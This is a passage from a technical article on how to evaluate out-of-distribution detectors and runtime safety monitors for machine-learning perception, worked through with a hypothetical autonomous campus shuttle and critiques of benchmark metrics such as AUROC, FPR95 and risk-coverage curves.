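| | Good light | Low sun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous model errors | 400 (5%) | 600 (30%) | 1,000 (10%) |
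| Errors the detector misses | 4 (1%) | 66 (11%) | 70 (7%) |

An engineer who weighted the two miss rates by the number of scenarios would get 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3% and report a detection rate of 0.97. The true rate is 0.93, because 60% of the errors happen in low sun. At 0.93 the shuttle causes nearly twice the permitted harm. Popov and Strigini warn against averaging this way and add that the covariance can have either sign, so an estimate that ignores it may be too high or too low and can't serve as a bound.

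The same problem arose earlier in systems with two channels, where either channel can bring the system to a safe state. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, both usually fail together more often than the once in a million that independence would imply. Littlewood and Rushby explain that this happens because some demands are harder than others. A failure of one channel makes it more likely that the demand is a hard one and that the other channel will fail too. Experiments with separately developed programs had already shown that engineers cannot assume independence.

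Littlewood and Rushby found that multiplying probabilities is safe when one channel is so simple that it may contain no faults at all. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, for example, a hard-wired system backed up a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of code. Suppose the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the simple one contains any fault. The probability that both fail on a given demand is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. Multiplying is valid here because whether the simple channel contains a fault is a property of its whole design, and knowing it doesn't help predict whether the complex channel will fail on a particular demand. The calculation uses the worst-case assumption that a faulty backup fails whenever the main channel does. Littlewood and Rushby then add another 1 in 100,000 for causes common to both channels.

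An OOD detector does not qualify for this exception. One missed error disproves perfection, and the shuttle's detector missed five out of 50. Even flawless code would not help much, because unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of model error. Littlewood and Rushby say that a monitored property indicates the event of interest better on some demands than on others, so engineers have to measure its performance as a reliability. For the shuttle, this means running the model and the detector together on the same scenarios and counting the model errors that the detector misses.

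### Shared causes and retraining

The camera is the most obvious shared cause of failure in the shuttle. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that takes the same inputs as the model it checks, as do most detectors in the previous sections. If 5% of the model's dangerous errors came from a camera fault that also left the detector's score unchanged, such as the image freezing on an empty road, d could not exceed 0.95 even if the detector caught every other dangerous error. The shuttle would need a separate check that the image is changing.

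Engineers can also create dependence while trying to reduce false alarms. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel although other tanks still held plenty. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but another computer discarded its warning unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms. The shuttle's engineers would make the same mistake if they suppressed alarms whenever the model was highly confident, because the detector is meant to catch confident wrong answers.

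Retraining the model can change d even if the detector stays the same. Suppose the model makes 100 dangerous errors in 1,000 must-catch scenarios and the detector misses three. Retraining removes 50 errors that the detector used to catch and introduces five new ones that it misses. The model now makes 55 errors, but eight go undetected, so d falls from 0.97 to 0.85. The shuttle's total harm nearly doubles, although its model makes almost half as many errors. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found a similar effect in simulated driving. Further training of the controller could make a separate safety monitor less effective, and could even make the vehicle less safe while making the controller's behaviour safer. Their simulation shows that the effect can occur, but doesn't measure how common it is on real roads.

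Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, agree that a monitor's results apply only to a particular model and operating domain. They also find the older checker model too simple for machine learning, because it classes each output as a success or a failure. A network may find three of four pedestrians, and missing one on the pavement is less dangerous than missing one in the road. The shuttle's equation has a related weakness: it uses the same e for caught and missed errors. If missed errors caused harm three times in ten instead of once in ten, they alone would cause 9 harms in 10 million hours at d = 0.97. Calculating the harm separately for each row of the must-catch list and adding the results removes part of this problem.

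### Fitting detection, decision and braking into the time available

Winther and Fredriksen set out claims that a safety case must support if it relies on a monitor and a fallback for protection. The monitor must hand over control before the system enters an unsafe state, the fallback must then be able to avoid that state, and neither the AI nor the monitor may interfere with the fallback. A detector that slowed the shuttle's brake controller by using too much of a shared computer's capacity would violate the requirement not to interfere.

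For an obstacle that comes into view at distance D, with the shuttle travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a, the time requirement is

t_detect + t_decide + v/(2a) ≤ D/v.

Here t_detect is the time from first view to the alarm, and t_decide is the delay before the brakes act. The right-hand side is the time to harm if the shuttle does not brake. The braking term is half the actual braking time, because the shuttle covers less ground as it slows.

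At 20 km/h, the detector has 1.0 second to detect an obstacle that appears 16 metres ahead, as the trolley does. At 15 km/h, the same obstacle would be 3.8 seconds away. Braking would take up 1.0 second and the delay 0.5 seconds, leaving 2.3 seconds for detection. A 15 km/h limit beside parked vans would therefore more than double the time for detection without any change to the detector.

Late appearances can decide whether the shuttle meets its requirement. Suppose they account for a fifth of the dangerous errors, and the detector catches 99% of the rest in time. It must then catch about 89% of the late ones in time for d to reach 0.97. If it caught only 80%, d would be about 0.95. A test that recorded whether an alarm came, but not when, could not distinguish these two cases.

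### Where the numbers could come from

Car makers already make related judgements using the automotive safety standard ISO 26262. Henriksson (2023) explains in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* that the standard rates each hazard by its severity, how often it can arise and how well people can control it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, which indicates how much risk reduction the hazard needs but doesn't give a rate per hour, so the shuttle's engineers would have to find the numbers elsewhere.

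| Input | Possible source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Campus incident records, site surveys, video from a trial with a driver | Omits scenarios that nobody has listed |
| p | Running the model on staged and recorded scenarios | Staged scenes may be easier than real ones |
| e | Simulation of collisions, near-miss records | Depends on how people react |
| d | Running the model and detector together on the same scenarios | Few natural errors to count |
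| q | Stopping tests on wet, worn and sloping surfaces | Some faults may appear only with age |
| F | Ordinary driving with the detector switched on | Changes with season and surroundings |
| s | Records of sudden stops by buses, simulation of following traffic | Harm is too rare to observe directly |

F is the easiest to measure. At the required rate, 1,000 hours of driving should produce about ten false alarms, and the engineers can complete these hours before the shuttle carries passengers.

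The weakest inputs are probably λ and s. An incomplete list of relevant encounters always makes λ too small. If the list covered only a quarter of them, the true λ would be 0.004 and only a perfect detector would be good enough. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend checking assumed hazard frequencies against hazard logs and incident reports once a system is in service. This would eventually correct λ, though possibly after someone has been hurt. It would be hard to check s this way, because the shuttle would drive 10 million hours on average for each injury caused by a false alarm. Yet if s were 5 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, false alarms alone would account for the entire hazard limit.

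The difficulty with p is choosing the right test cases. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing credible for failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, provided that cases occur as often in the test as in operation and testers can reliably recognise a failure. A p of 0.1 is well within that range, but staged scenes are unlikely to match the mix on the road. The mix can also change. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) addresses this by feeding a measure of distribution shift into a probabilistic model of the whole system to update the risk estimate during operation. The demonstration used simulated vehicles driving in convoy. An ordinary alarm log is a poor substitute because, as *CUBICS* (2026) points out, runtime monitors typically report only whether something has violated a constraint, not the probability of failure.

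Popov and Strigini caution that a checker's success on artificial faults may be unrelated to its success on real ones. Engineers with too few natural errors to estimate d therefore may not get a reliable estimate by damaging the network or corrupting its images. Popov and Strigini accept estimates from artificial faults where the physics supports them, for example when an intense beam of radiation reproduces the faults that cosmic rays cause in a computer. Nobody has a comparable argument that random damage to a network reproduces the errors it would make on a roll of grey carpet.

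Uncertainty in the inputs also adds up. Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule for combining two uncertain bounds: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The same reasoning works for the shuttle because the harm increases with every input except d, and decreases as d increases. If the engineers are 95% confident in a cautious bound for each of the seven inputs, they can be at least 65% confident in the harm limit without assuming that their doubts are independent. To guarantee 95% confidence in the limit this way, they would need about 99.3% confidence in each bound, which is hard to imagine achieving for λ or s.

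## What the usual benchmark metrics show and leave out

The shuttle needs a detector that catches at least 97% of dangerous errors in time and raises at most one false alarm in 100 hours. Research papers on candidate detectors seldom give either figure. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), studies of image models usually report AUROC, AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve), and FPR95 (the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate). Some studies add the best F1 score or the expected calibration error.

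In these benchmarks, the detection rate usually covers all unfamiliar images, not just dangerous errors. The metrics also have problems of their own.

### AUROC and the choice of threshold

A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. AUROC is the area under this curve, and it measures how well the scores rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. It suits an early comparison of scoring methods, before a threshold has been chosen, and it doesn't depend on what fraction of the test images are unfamiliar.

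Suppose two detectors have ROC curves made of straight lines. Detector A's curve rises from zero to 80% detection at 1% false alarms, then climbs slowly to 100% detection at 100% false alarms. Detector B's curve rises steadily to 100% detection at 21% false alarms and stays there. The areas are

A: ½ × 0.01 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.80 + 1) × 0.99 = 0.004 + 0.891 = 0.895

B: ½ × 0.21 × 1 + 0.79 × 1 = 0.105 + 0.790 = 0.895.

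| False-alarm rate per image | A's detection rate | B's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 4.8% |
| 21% | 84% | 100% |

Detector B might be the better choice for selecting medical scans for a second reading, where a false alarm wastes a few minutes. Detector A is far better if the false-alarm rate must stay at 1%. AUROC can't distinguish them because it weights all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100% equally, and 99% of that range lies above 1%.

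AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If every familiar image scored below 0.50 and every unfamiliar one between 0.51 and 0.60, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but the alarm would never sound at the shuttle's threshold of 0.80. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) therefore propose a metric that also measures how far apart the two groups of scores lie. It averages the miss rate and the false-alarm rate over all thresholds between 0 and 1, so lower is better. On one pair of image sets, a detector with an AUROC of 0.991 scored 0.34 on the new metric, while one with an AUROC of 0.974 scored 0.26, so the new metric reversed their ranking. Its weakness is that rescaling the scores changes it. The researchers recommend reporting the two error rates at a fixed threshold alongside it.

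### FPR95 and the shuttle's false-alarm allowance

FPR95 uses a single threshold. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a widely used detector called ODIN, follows the usual convention of treating familiar images as positive. Under this convention, FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images the detector misses when it falsely flags 5% of familiar ones.

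At ten images a second, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 1,800 familiar images an hour, or 180,000 in 100 hours. The shuttle is allowed one false alarm in that time. Even if the flagged images came in unbroken runs of 20 and each run caused only one stop, the shuttle would stop needlessly 9,000 times. A good FPR95 is therefore almost no guide to how many unfamiliar images the detector would catch at a threshold the shuttle could use.

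Industrial sorting has a similar but milder problem. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed more than 3 million small objects, most of them foods, as they fell through a sorting machine. They argue that rejecting 5% of good products is usually unacceptable and propose FPR99, which uses a threshold that accepts 99% of familiar images. They tested 22 detectors on networks trained to recognise various foods. The unfamiliar images included other foods, glass and stones, ordinary photographs, and simulated camera faults.

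| Detector | AUROC | Unfamiliar images missed at 5% false alarms | Missed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 0.91 | 32% | 71% |
| ATS | 0.89 | 32% | 43% |

OpenMax has a slightly higher AUROC than the other detector and the same FPR95, but it misses far more foreign objects at the stricter threshold. A factory that chose it for its AUROC would let many more of them through.

Even 1% is much too high for the shuttle, which is allowed one false alarm in 3.6 million images. The largest set of familiar test images in ICONIC-444 has about 104,000, which is too few to measure a rate that low. The shuttle's camera would take that many in less than three hours. FPR95 is a fair way to compare detectors when a person can check the rejected images and a 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable, as in sorting a photograph archive.

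### Precision when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. If a share u of the inputs is unfamiliar, and the detector flags a share d of those and a share f of the familiar ones, then

precision = ud / [ud + (1 − u)f].

At A's best setting, with d = 0.80 and f = 0.01, precision falls quickly as unfamiliar inputs become rarer.

| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar | Precision |
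|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 44.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% |

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (another name for the detection rate). The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) calls AUPR more informative than AUROC when the positive class, here the unfamiliar images, is rare. That is true if unfamiliar images are about as rare in the test as in service, but many benchmarks contain thousands of both familiar and unfamiliar images. The same detector, A, has an AUPR of 0.92 when half the images are unfamiliar and 0.06 when one in 1,000 is.

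AUPR also depends on which class counts as positive. If familiar images are the positive class and make up 999 of every 1,000 images, a detector that assigns scores at random gets an AUPR of about 0.999. AUPR is useful for comparing detectors on the same test set, provided that the study reports the proportion of familiar images and the positive class.

Low precision doesn't by itself make a detector unsafe. On the shuttle's figures, the model makes one dangerous error in must-catch scenarios every 10,000 hours, and the allowance is 100 false alarms in that time. A detector that caught every dangerous error and used its full allowance would have a precision of about 1% and still meet the requirement. Precision matters more when a person has to respond, because someone who has dealt with 100 false alarms may ignore the next alarm.

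### F1 and the cost of each mistake

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In terms of counts, it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Studies often report the best F1 over all thresholds, which shows how good a compromise between misses and false alarms the detector can reach on that test set. This is reasonable when the two mistakes cost about the same and the test has the same mix of inputs as the task.

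F1 gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight. For the shuttle, an uncorrected dangerous error causes harm one time in 10 and a false alarm one time in 100,000, so a miss is 10,000 times as likely to cause harm. But opportunities for false alarms are far more common than dangerous errors, and the balance between the two in F1 depends on the mix of images in the test set.

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), Dang, Delmas and colleagues set thresholds for 24 monitors by maximising F1, using nine kinds of threat and four ways of assembling the tuning data. In 116 of the 864 experiments, the resulting threshold rejected every image in the evaluation set. They attribute this to tuning sets in which one class far outnumbered the other.

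Suppose 90% of the images used to tune detector A call for an alarm. At the setting that gives 1% false alarms, its F1 is 0.89. If the alarm sounds for every image, precision is 90%, recall is 100% and F1 rises to 0.95. Maximising F1 would therefore keep the shuttle stopped all the time. To avoid this, Dang and colleagues tried repeating images from the smaller class, and also tried replacing F1 with the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of correct predictions that the detector accepts.

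The next table compares A and B on a test set where half the images are unfamiliar.

| Metric | A | B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.895 | 0.895 | Neither |
| AUPR, unfamiliar images positive | 0.92 | 0.83 | A |
| FPR95, familiar images positive (misses at 5% false alarms) | 19% | 76% | A |
| FPR95, unfamiliar images positive (false alarms at 95% detection) | 75% | 20% | B |
| Best F1 | 0.88 | 0.90 | B |

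Someone who wanted to recommend either detector could find a standard metric to support it, so an engineer should decide which metric matters, and why, before seeing the results. The two FPR95 rows also show that mixing up the conventions can reverse a comparison.

### Thresholds tuned on the test data

The shuttle has one threshold in service, and it has to work for carpets, trolleys and everything else. Benchmarks often use the test images to set a new threshold for each unfamiliar dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured the effect on ODIN, with a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles and tested on three sets of unfamiliar images. The table covers two of these sets: a varied collection called Tiny ImageNet, and photographs of house numbers.

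| How they set the threshold | False alarms | Tiny ImageNet images missed | House numbers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each set, so that misses equal false alarms | 4.7% and 18.5% | 4.7% | 18.5% |
| Once, to accept 95% of familiar images | 5.0% | 4.3% | 50.9% |
| Once, using a separate set of unfamiliar images | 19.6% | 0.5% | 17.0% |

No single threshold keeps both of ODIN's errors below 5% on one set and below 19% on the other, as the first row seems to suggest. With false alarms held at 5%, the detector misses half the house numbers, and reducing those misses to 17% takes nearly four times as many false alarms.

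Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold using familiar data, or unfamiliar images kept out of the final test, and then applying it to every test set. Researchers who tune on unfamiliar images must still choose which ones to use. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) found that a detector's FPR95 varied with the set used to tune it, and that researchers typically choose this set ad hoc because they can't foresee what the detector will encounter.

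Dang and colleagues raise a more basic objection to tuning on the threat under test. Engineers who had examples of the situations their network would meet would normally add them to its training data, and the detector is there for the situations they did not foresee. The objection is weaker for the shuttle's must-catch list, which names some situations in advance. But engineers who set the threshold with staged trolley scenes still need different trolley scenes to measure the detection rate, and that rate won't apply to scenarios missing from the list.

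### Whether rankings hold across datasets

A benchmark can't supply the final figures, and its top-ranked detector may not be the best one to buy. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared well-known detectors on 16 pairs of datasets, one familiar and one unfamiliar, and found that no detector was inherently better than the others. Larger studies from 2025 and 2026 reached the same conclusion.

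A detector's score can vary greatly between datasets. *RankOOD* (2025) includes results for networks trained on a standard set of 100 kinds of object. A detector called MDSEns had an AUROC of 0.98 when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, but only 0.42 when they were photographs of places, which is worse than guessing. MSP, a simple method that uses the network's highest class probability, scored 0.76 on the digits and 0.79 on the places. Which detector looks better therefore depends on the dataset, and the shuttle will not encounter either of these datasets in operation.

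AUROC also depends on how the network was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on each of 56 networks that had the same architecture and training images but different training methods, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. How far the unfamiliar images differed from the familiar ones accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than the network or the detector alone.

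SCALE had the best average rank in that study, although it came about fifth on a typical network. On ICONIC-444's images of falling objects, it ranked 14th of 22 detectors by AUROC. The researchers suggest that such reversals occur because SCALE and similar methods, which adjust the network's internal activations, were developed mostly on varied everyday photographs. The sorting machine's images all show one object against the same blue background, which seems to favour methods that compare internal features.

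Some of this instability may be predictable. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that the leading family of detectors changed with the type of network and the severity of the shift. They then trained a simple model to recommend a shortlist of detectors from the geometry of a network's final features, without any unfamiliar images for that network. When they fitted the model on one architecture and tested it on another, the best detector on the shortlist came closer to the best one available than any fixed choice did, reducing the average shortfall by 55–80%. This is a promising way to choose candidates, but the result counts only the best detector on the shortlist, and someone still has to identify it.

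All these studies used networks that assign one label to an image, so their rankings are weak evidence about which detector would suit the shuttle's model. The studies are better evidence that a detector that ranks high on other models and images still has to be tested on the shuttle's own.

### Small changes in a trained network

An earlier experiment showed that a detector's AUROC can change even when engineers keep the same architecture, data and training settings. For *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) trained four image classifiers, saved a copy of each after every tenth pass through the training data, and tested three detectors on every copy. Many copies differed in accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet AUROC varied by as much as 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and 20 points on images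 of house numbers.

Poor tuning could explain some of this for ODIN and OpenMax, which have settings to adjust, but it can't explain all of it, because MSP, the third detector, has none. Henriksson and colleagues found nothing in the training results to indicate which copies would work well with a detector.

The networks and images are old, and the variation may be larger or smaller in a current model. The shuttle's engineers still can't assume that a detector works as well as before just because the retrained model is equally accurate. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection either. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level reached by the standard training method, then declined slightly.

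### What calibration error leaves open

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, for example 80–90% and 90–100%, and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. A low ECE is useful evidence when another component treats confidence as a probability, for instance when a planner weighs a 70% chance that an object is a pedestrian.

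Cheng and colleagues argue that a low ECE does not directly support a safety claim. Suppose the shuttle's model is 90% confident in every output. It is right on 95% of the images taken in good light, which are 80% of the total, and on 70% of the rest, which are taken in low sun. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the ECE is zero. The model is still wrong on 10% of all images, and its confidence stays at 90% in low sun, where it is wrong on 30%.

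Cheng and colleagues add that pursuing a low ECE can lead to needless engineering. If the model were right on 99.99% of the outputs that the detector accepts but assigned them only 60% confidence, the ECE would be about 0.40. Correcting the confidence values would not prevent any accidents unless another component used them.

One proposed alternative to the usual benchmark metrics is to show that the network's error rate is below a set limit on the inputs that the detector accepts. Plotting this error rate against the share of inputs accepted gives a risk-coverage curve. This criterion is much closer to what a safety case requires, but it doesn't distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones or timely alarms from late ones.

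Evaluators usually calculate expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar images, so a low ECE may not mean that a network's confidence is reliable on unfamiliar ones. The networks in ICONIC-444 had an ECE between 0.4% and 4.8%, which Krumpl and colleagues take as a sign of reliable confidence estimates. But maximum softmax probability (MSP), which uses that same confidence to detect unfamiliar images, missed 62% of them on average when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images.

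### Screening candidates

AUROC can rule a detector out. A ROC curve never falls as the false-alarm rate rises, so if a detector reaches detection rate d at false-alarm rate f, the area under its curve is at least

AUROC ≥ d(1 − f).

The shuttle needs d = 0.97 with f close to zero, so a detector with an AUROC clearly below 0.97 can't meet the requirement at any threshold. This eliminates both A and B. For this test to be valid, the engineers must calculate AUROC by comparing dangerous errors in must-catch scenarios with ordinary driving where the outputs are safe. They must also score whole episodes, because one timely alarm is enough. Each dangerous episode gets the detector's highest score before the last moment when an alarm would be useful, and each stretch of ordinary driving of similar length gets the highest score within it.

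A high AUROC is weak evidence that a detector is adequate for a safety-critical task. For example, a detector whose ROC curve rises in a straight line to 100% detection at a 2% false-alarm rate has an AUROC of 0.99. But if its threshold were set to allow only one false alarm in 100 hours, it would detect almost no out-of-distribution inputs.

The metrics can also expose gross weaknesses with little effort. When Henriksson and colleagues gave random noise to one of their networks, ODIN's AUROC was 0.055, meaning it nearly always rated the noise as more familiar than real photographs. The network had responded more strongly to noise than to the images it was trained for. A camera fault on the shuttle could produce similar images, so an engineer could use this result, without further statistics, to reject the combination of ODIN and this network or to add a separate check for camera faults.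 An average over several datasets can hide such a failure, so it helps to look at the worst result first.

Small differences between the top-ranked detectors matter less. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report groups of detectors that their statistical tests could not separate, rather than a single winner. The shuttle's engineers could likewise keep the whole leading group, then choose from it by counting how many of the shuttle model's dangerous errors each detector catches in time.

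## Measuring what the detector changes in the task

Counting the dangerous errors each detector catches in time can identify the best of the leading group. The shuttle's operator also needs to know how many wrong outputs still reach the brakes and how much the alarms reduce service. Engineers can measure this by counting accepted errors or, with more work, accidents in a simulation.

### Errors among accepted outputs

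Coverage is the share of the model's outputs that the detector accepts. Selective risk is the share of those accepted outputs that are wrong:

coverage = accepted outputs / all outputs

selective risk = wrong accepted outputs / accepted outputs.

In the shuttle's first test set of 1,000 images, the detector rejected 45 images with dangerously wrong outputs and 19 with safe ones. It accepted the other 936, five of which had dangerously wrong outputs. Coverage was therefore 93.6%, and selective risk was 5/936, or about 0.53%, compared with 5% without a detector.

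A stricter threshold rejects more images, which lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommends the curve because handling rejected inputs is usually expensive, so the operating cost is determined by coverage, which a ROC curve doesn't show.

Henriksson uses the curve to check requirements on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Suppose the labelled areas must overlap the true ones by 95%, and the network must still label at least half of the pixels. The network fails the overlap requirement on its own. A threshold strict enough to reduce the risk to 5% gives 62% coverage, so the network then meets both requirements. If the requirement were 98% overlap, no threshold would be strict enough, and the developers would have to relax the requirement, train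 the network further or narrow the ODD. This curve comes from the network's training images, so it is probably too favourable.

Selective risk depends heavily on the mix of images. If the shuttle's engineers added 9,000 images of empty road, all of which the model got right and the detector accepted, selective risk would fall from 0.53% to 0.05%, even though the detector would still miss the same five errors.

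How the engineers count errors also matters. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk for any measure of loss, so a missed pedestrian could count ten times as much as a missed kerb. Most studies count every error equally. *UtilityBench* (2026), a study of language models, proves that two systems can then have the same selective risk at every coverage even though one makes more serious errors, and that weighting errors by seriousness can reverse a ranking.

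### Summarising the curve in one number

The usual summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives too much weight to errors on the images with the highest confidence scores. At low coverage the system accepts only a few images, so one error is a large share of them. In a set of 1,000 images, an error on the highest-scoring image adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error on the 500th.

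In one reported comparison on a standard set of small photographs, one method had higher accuracy and ranked errors better than another, but had a worse area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Much of the difference came from a few high-confidence errors, out of 446 in total, on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all images instead of the number of accepted images. This gives the residual hazard, and AUGRC is its average over all levels of coverage. An error on the most trusted image then adds only twice as much to AUGRC as an error on the 500th. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

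AUGRC is the better summary of the two, but like AUROC, it averages over thresholds that the shuttle could never use, including ones that reject half of all images. Traub and colleagues intend AUGRC for developing and comparing methods. For a particular application, they describe evaluation at a fixed threshold, which the shuttle's safety case needs.

### Three networks on unfamiliar roads

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested whether rejecting some pixels could keep a network usable on data unlike its training data. They used three networks that label every pixel, all trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes mostly from German cities. The detector compared the network's output for each pixel with typical correct outputs for the same class and rejected the pixel if the two were too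 far apart. They assumed that the task required at most 15% risk, measured as one minus the overlap between predicted and true areas, and at least 50% coverage.

The table shows how much coverage remained once the risk was down to 15%.

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab with MobileNet | DeepLab with ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, images not used in training | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| KITTI-360, from Karlsruhe | 86% | 46% | 93% |
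| A2D2, from south-eastern Germany | 0.3% | 0.01% | 43% |
| BDD100K, from the United States | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.6% |

On the American images, the detector had to reject almost every pixel to reach 15% risk. To keep half the pixels, the developers would have had to accept about 29% risk even with the best network.

For DeepLab with ResNet, AUROC was higher on the American images (0.73) than on A2D2 (0.69), although the remaining coverage was 0.6% on the American images and 43% on A2D2. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, and the network made many more of them on the American images.

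These results are optimistic because the researchers varied the threshold separately for each image, which a car couldn't do on the road. However, differences in labelling between the datasets can be counted as network errors, which may make the results look worse than they should. A stricter threshold sometimes raised the risk because the detector was discarding too many correct pixels.

Pixel coverage is also a poor measure of usefulness for a vehicle. At 50% coverage, the accepted pixels could all be road and sky, with a pedestrian in the rejected half. Henriksson and colleagues add that rejecting a prediction doesn't remove the danger. The vehicle still has to respond, for example by proceeding with caution, and neither selective risk nor coverage measures whether that response helps.

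### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin and colleagues include the response by scoring what happens after each output. In their scheme, every later moment earns a safety reward and a mission reward. A collision might earn a safety reward of −1, for example, and each moment in which the vehicle is moving a mission reward of 1. The return is the sum of these rewards until the end of the episode. They compare the returns for the model alone, the model with the detector, and a perfect model:

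safety gain = mean of (safety return with detector − safety return of model alone)

residual hazard = mean of (safety return of perfect model − safety return with detector)

availability cost = mean of (mission return of model alone − mission return with detector).

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard without a detector. With the values used earlier for the shuttle, the model alone causes 100 harms per 10 million hours, and the model with the required detector causes 5. The safety gain is 95 and the residual hazard is 5. If the detector caused more harm through false alarms than it prevented, the safety gain would be negative.

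Nobody can calculate every future consequence of an output, so evaluators have to simplify. The simplest approach treats each accepted error as one unit of hazard and each rejected correct output as one unit of lost service. The three metrics then become counts:

safety gain = caught errors / all outputs

residual hazard = missed errors / all outputs

availability cost = false alarms / all outputs.

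For the shuttle's 1,000 images, the safety gain is 4.5%. Dividing it by the 5% of outputs that were wrong gives the 90% detection rate.

This simplification leaves out the harm that false alarms cause. Measured in counts, the shuttle detector's safety gain is higher at a detection rate of 0.99 than at the required 0.97. But the gain is lower when measured in harms, at 88 per 10 million hours instead of 95, because the 0.99 setting raises ten times as many false alarms.

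### From wrong boxes to accidents

Guerin and colleagues calculated the metrics at both levels for a simulated car. In each run, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars. The car braked if its object detector found a pedestrian in a critical area ahead. The monitor raised an alarm if the image had too little contrast or if bounding boxes appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with twelve kinds of image disturbance, such as smoke, sun flare and noise.

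They also tested a drone that must find an emergency landing site after losing its position. A network labels the ground below, and the system proposes sites without roads or buildings. The monitor re-examines each site at higher resolution and rejects any where it finds something forbidden. If no site remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The test used 420 images, most with added disturbances such as fog or blur.

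The last column of the table is the safety gain divided by the sum of safety gain and residual hazard.

| Test | What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
| Car | Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |
| Drone | Proposed sites | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not measured | 81% |
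| Drone | Site finally used | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not measured | 34% |

The car's monitor performed well on individual frames, catching three quarters of the errors and wrongly rejecting only 6.5% of frames. Without it, about eight of the 53 runs would have ended in an accident, and it prevented only about half of those. It also cut driving time by 80%. Emergency braking ended the run, so one early alarm eliminated all the remaining frames. If the false alarms had come at random, the first would have come after about 15 of the 220 frames.

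The shuttle could lose service in the same way. If each of the 36 needless stops an hour in the first example lasted a minute, the shuttle would stand still 60% of the time.

For the drone, the second score is lower because rejecting a good site can be dangerous. If the drone has no other safe site, it may come down by parachute on a road. Scoring the proposed sites misses this danger because it counts only the unsafe ones that the monitor accepts or rejects. However, the fall in safety gain from 0.805 to 0.108 overstates the difference. The first pair of figures adds up to 1, so it apparently covers only unsafe sites, while the second pair adds up to 0.32. On a common scale, the share of hazard removed still falls from 81% to 34%.

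Engineers can use an error-level score to find out which mistakes a detector misses, and they need only labelled images to compute it. To support a claim about injuries, they must also show how errors and alarms lead to injuries. For the shuttle, they can do this with the earlier estimates of how often harm follows an error, how often the fallback fails and how much harm false alarms cause.

### Three monitors on a runway approach

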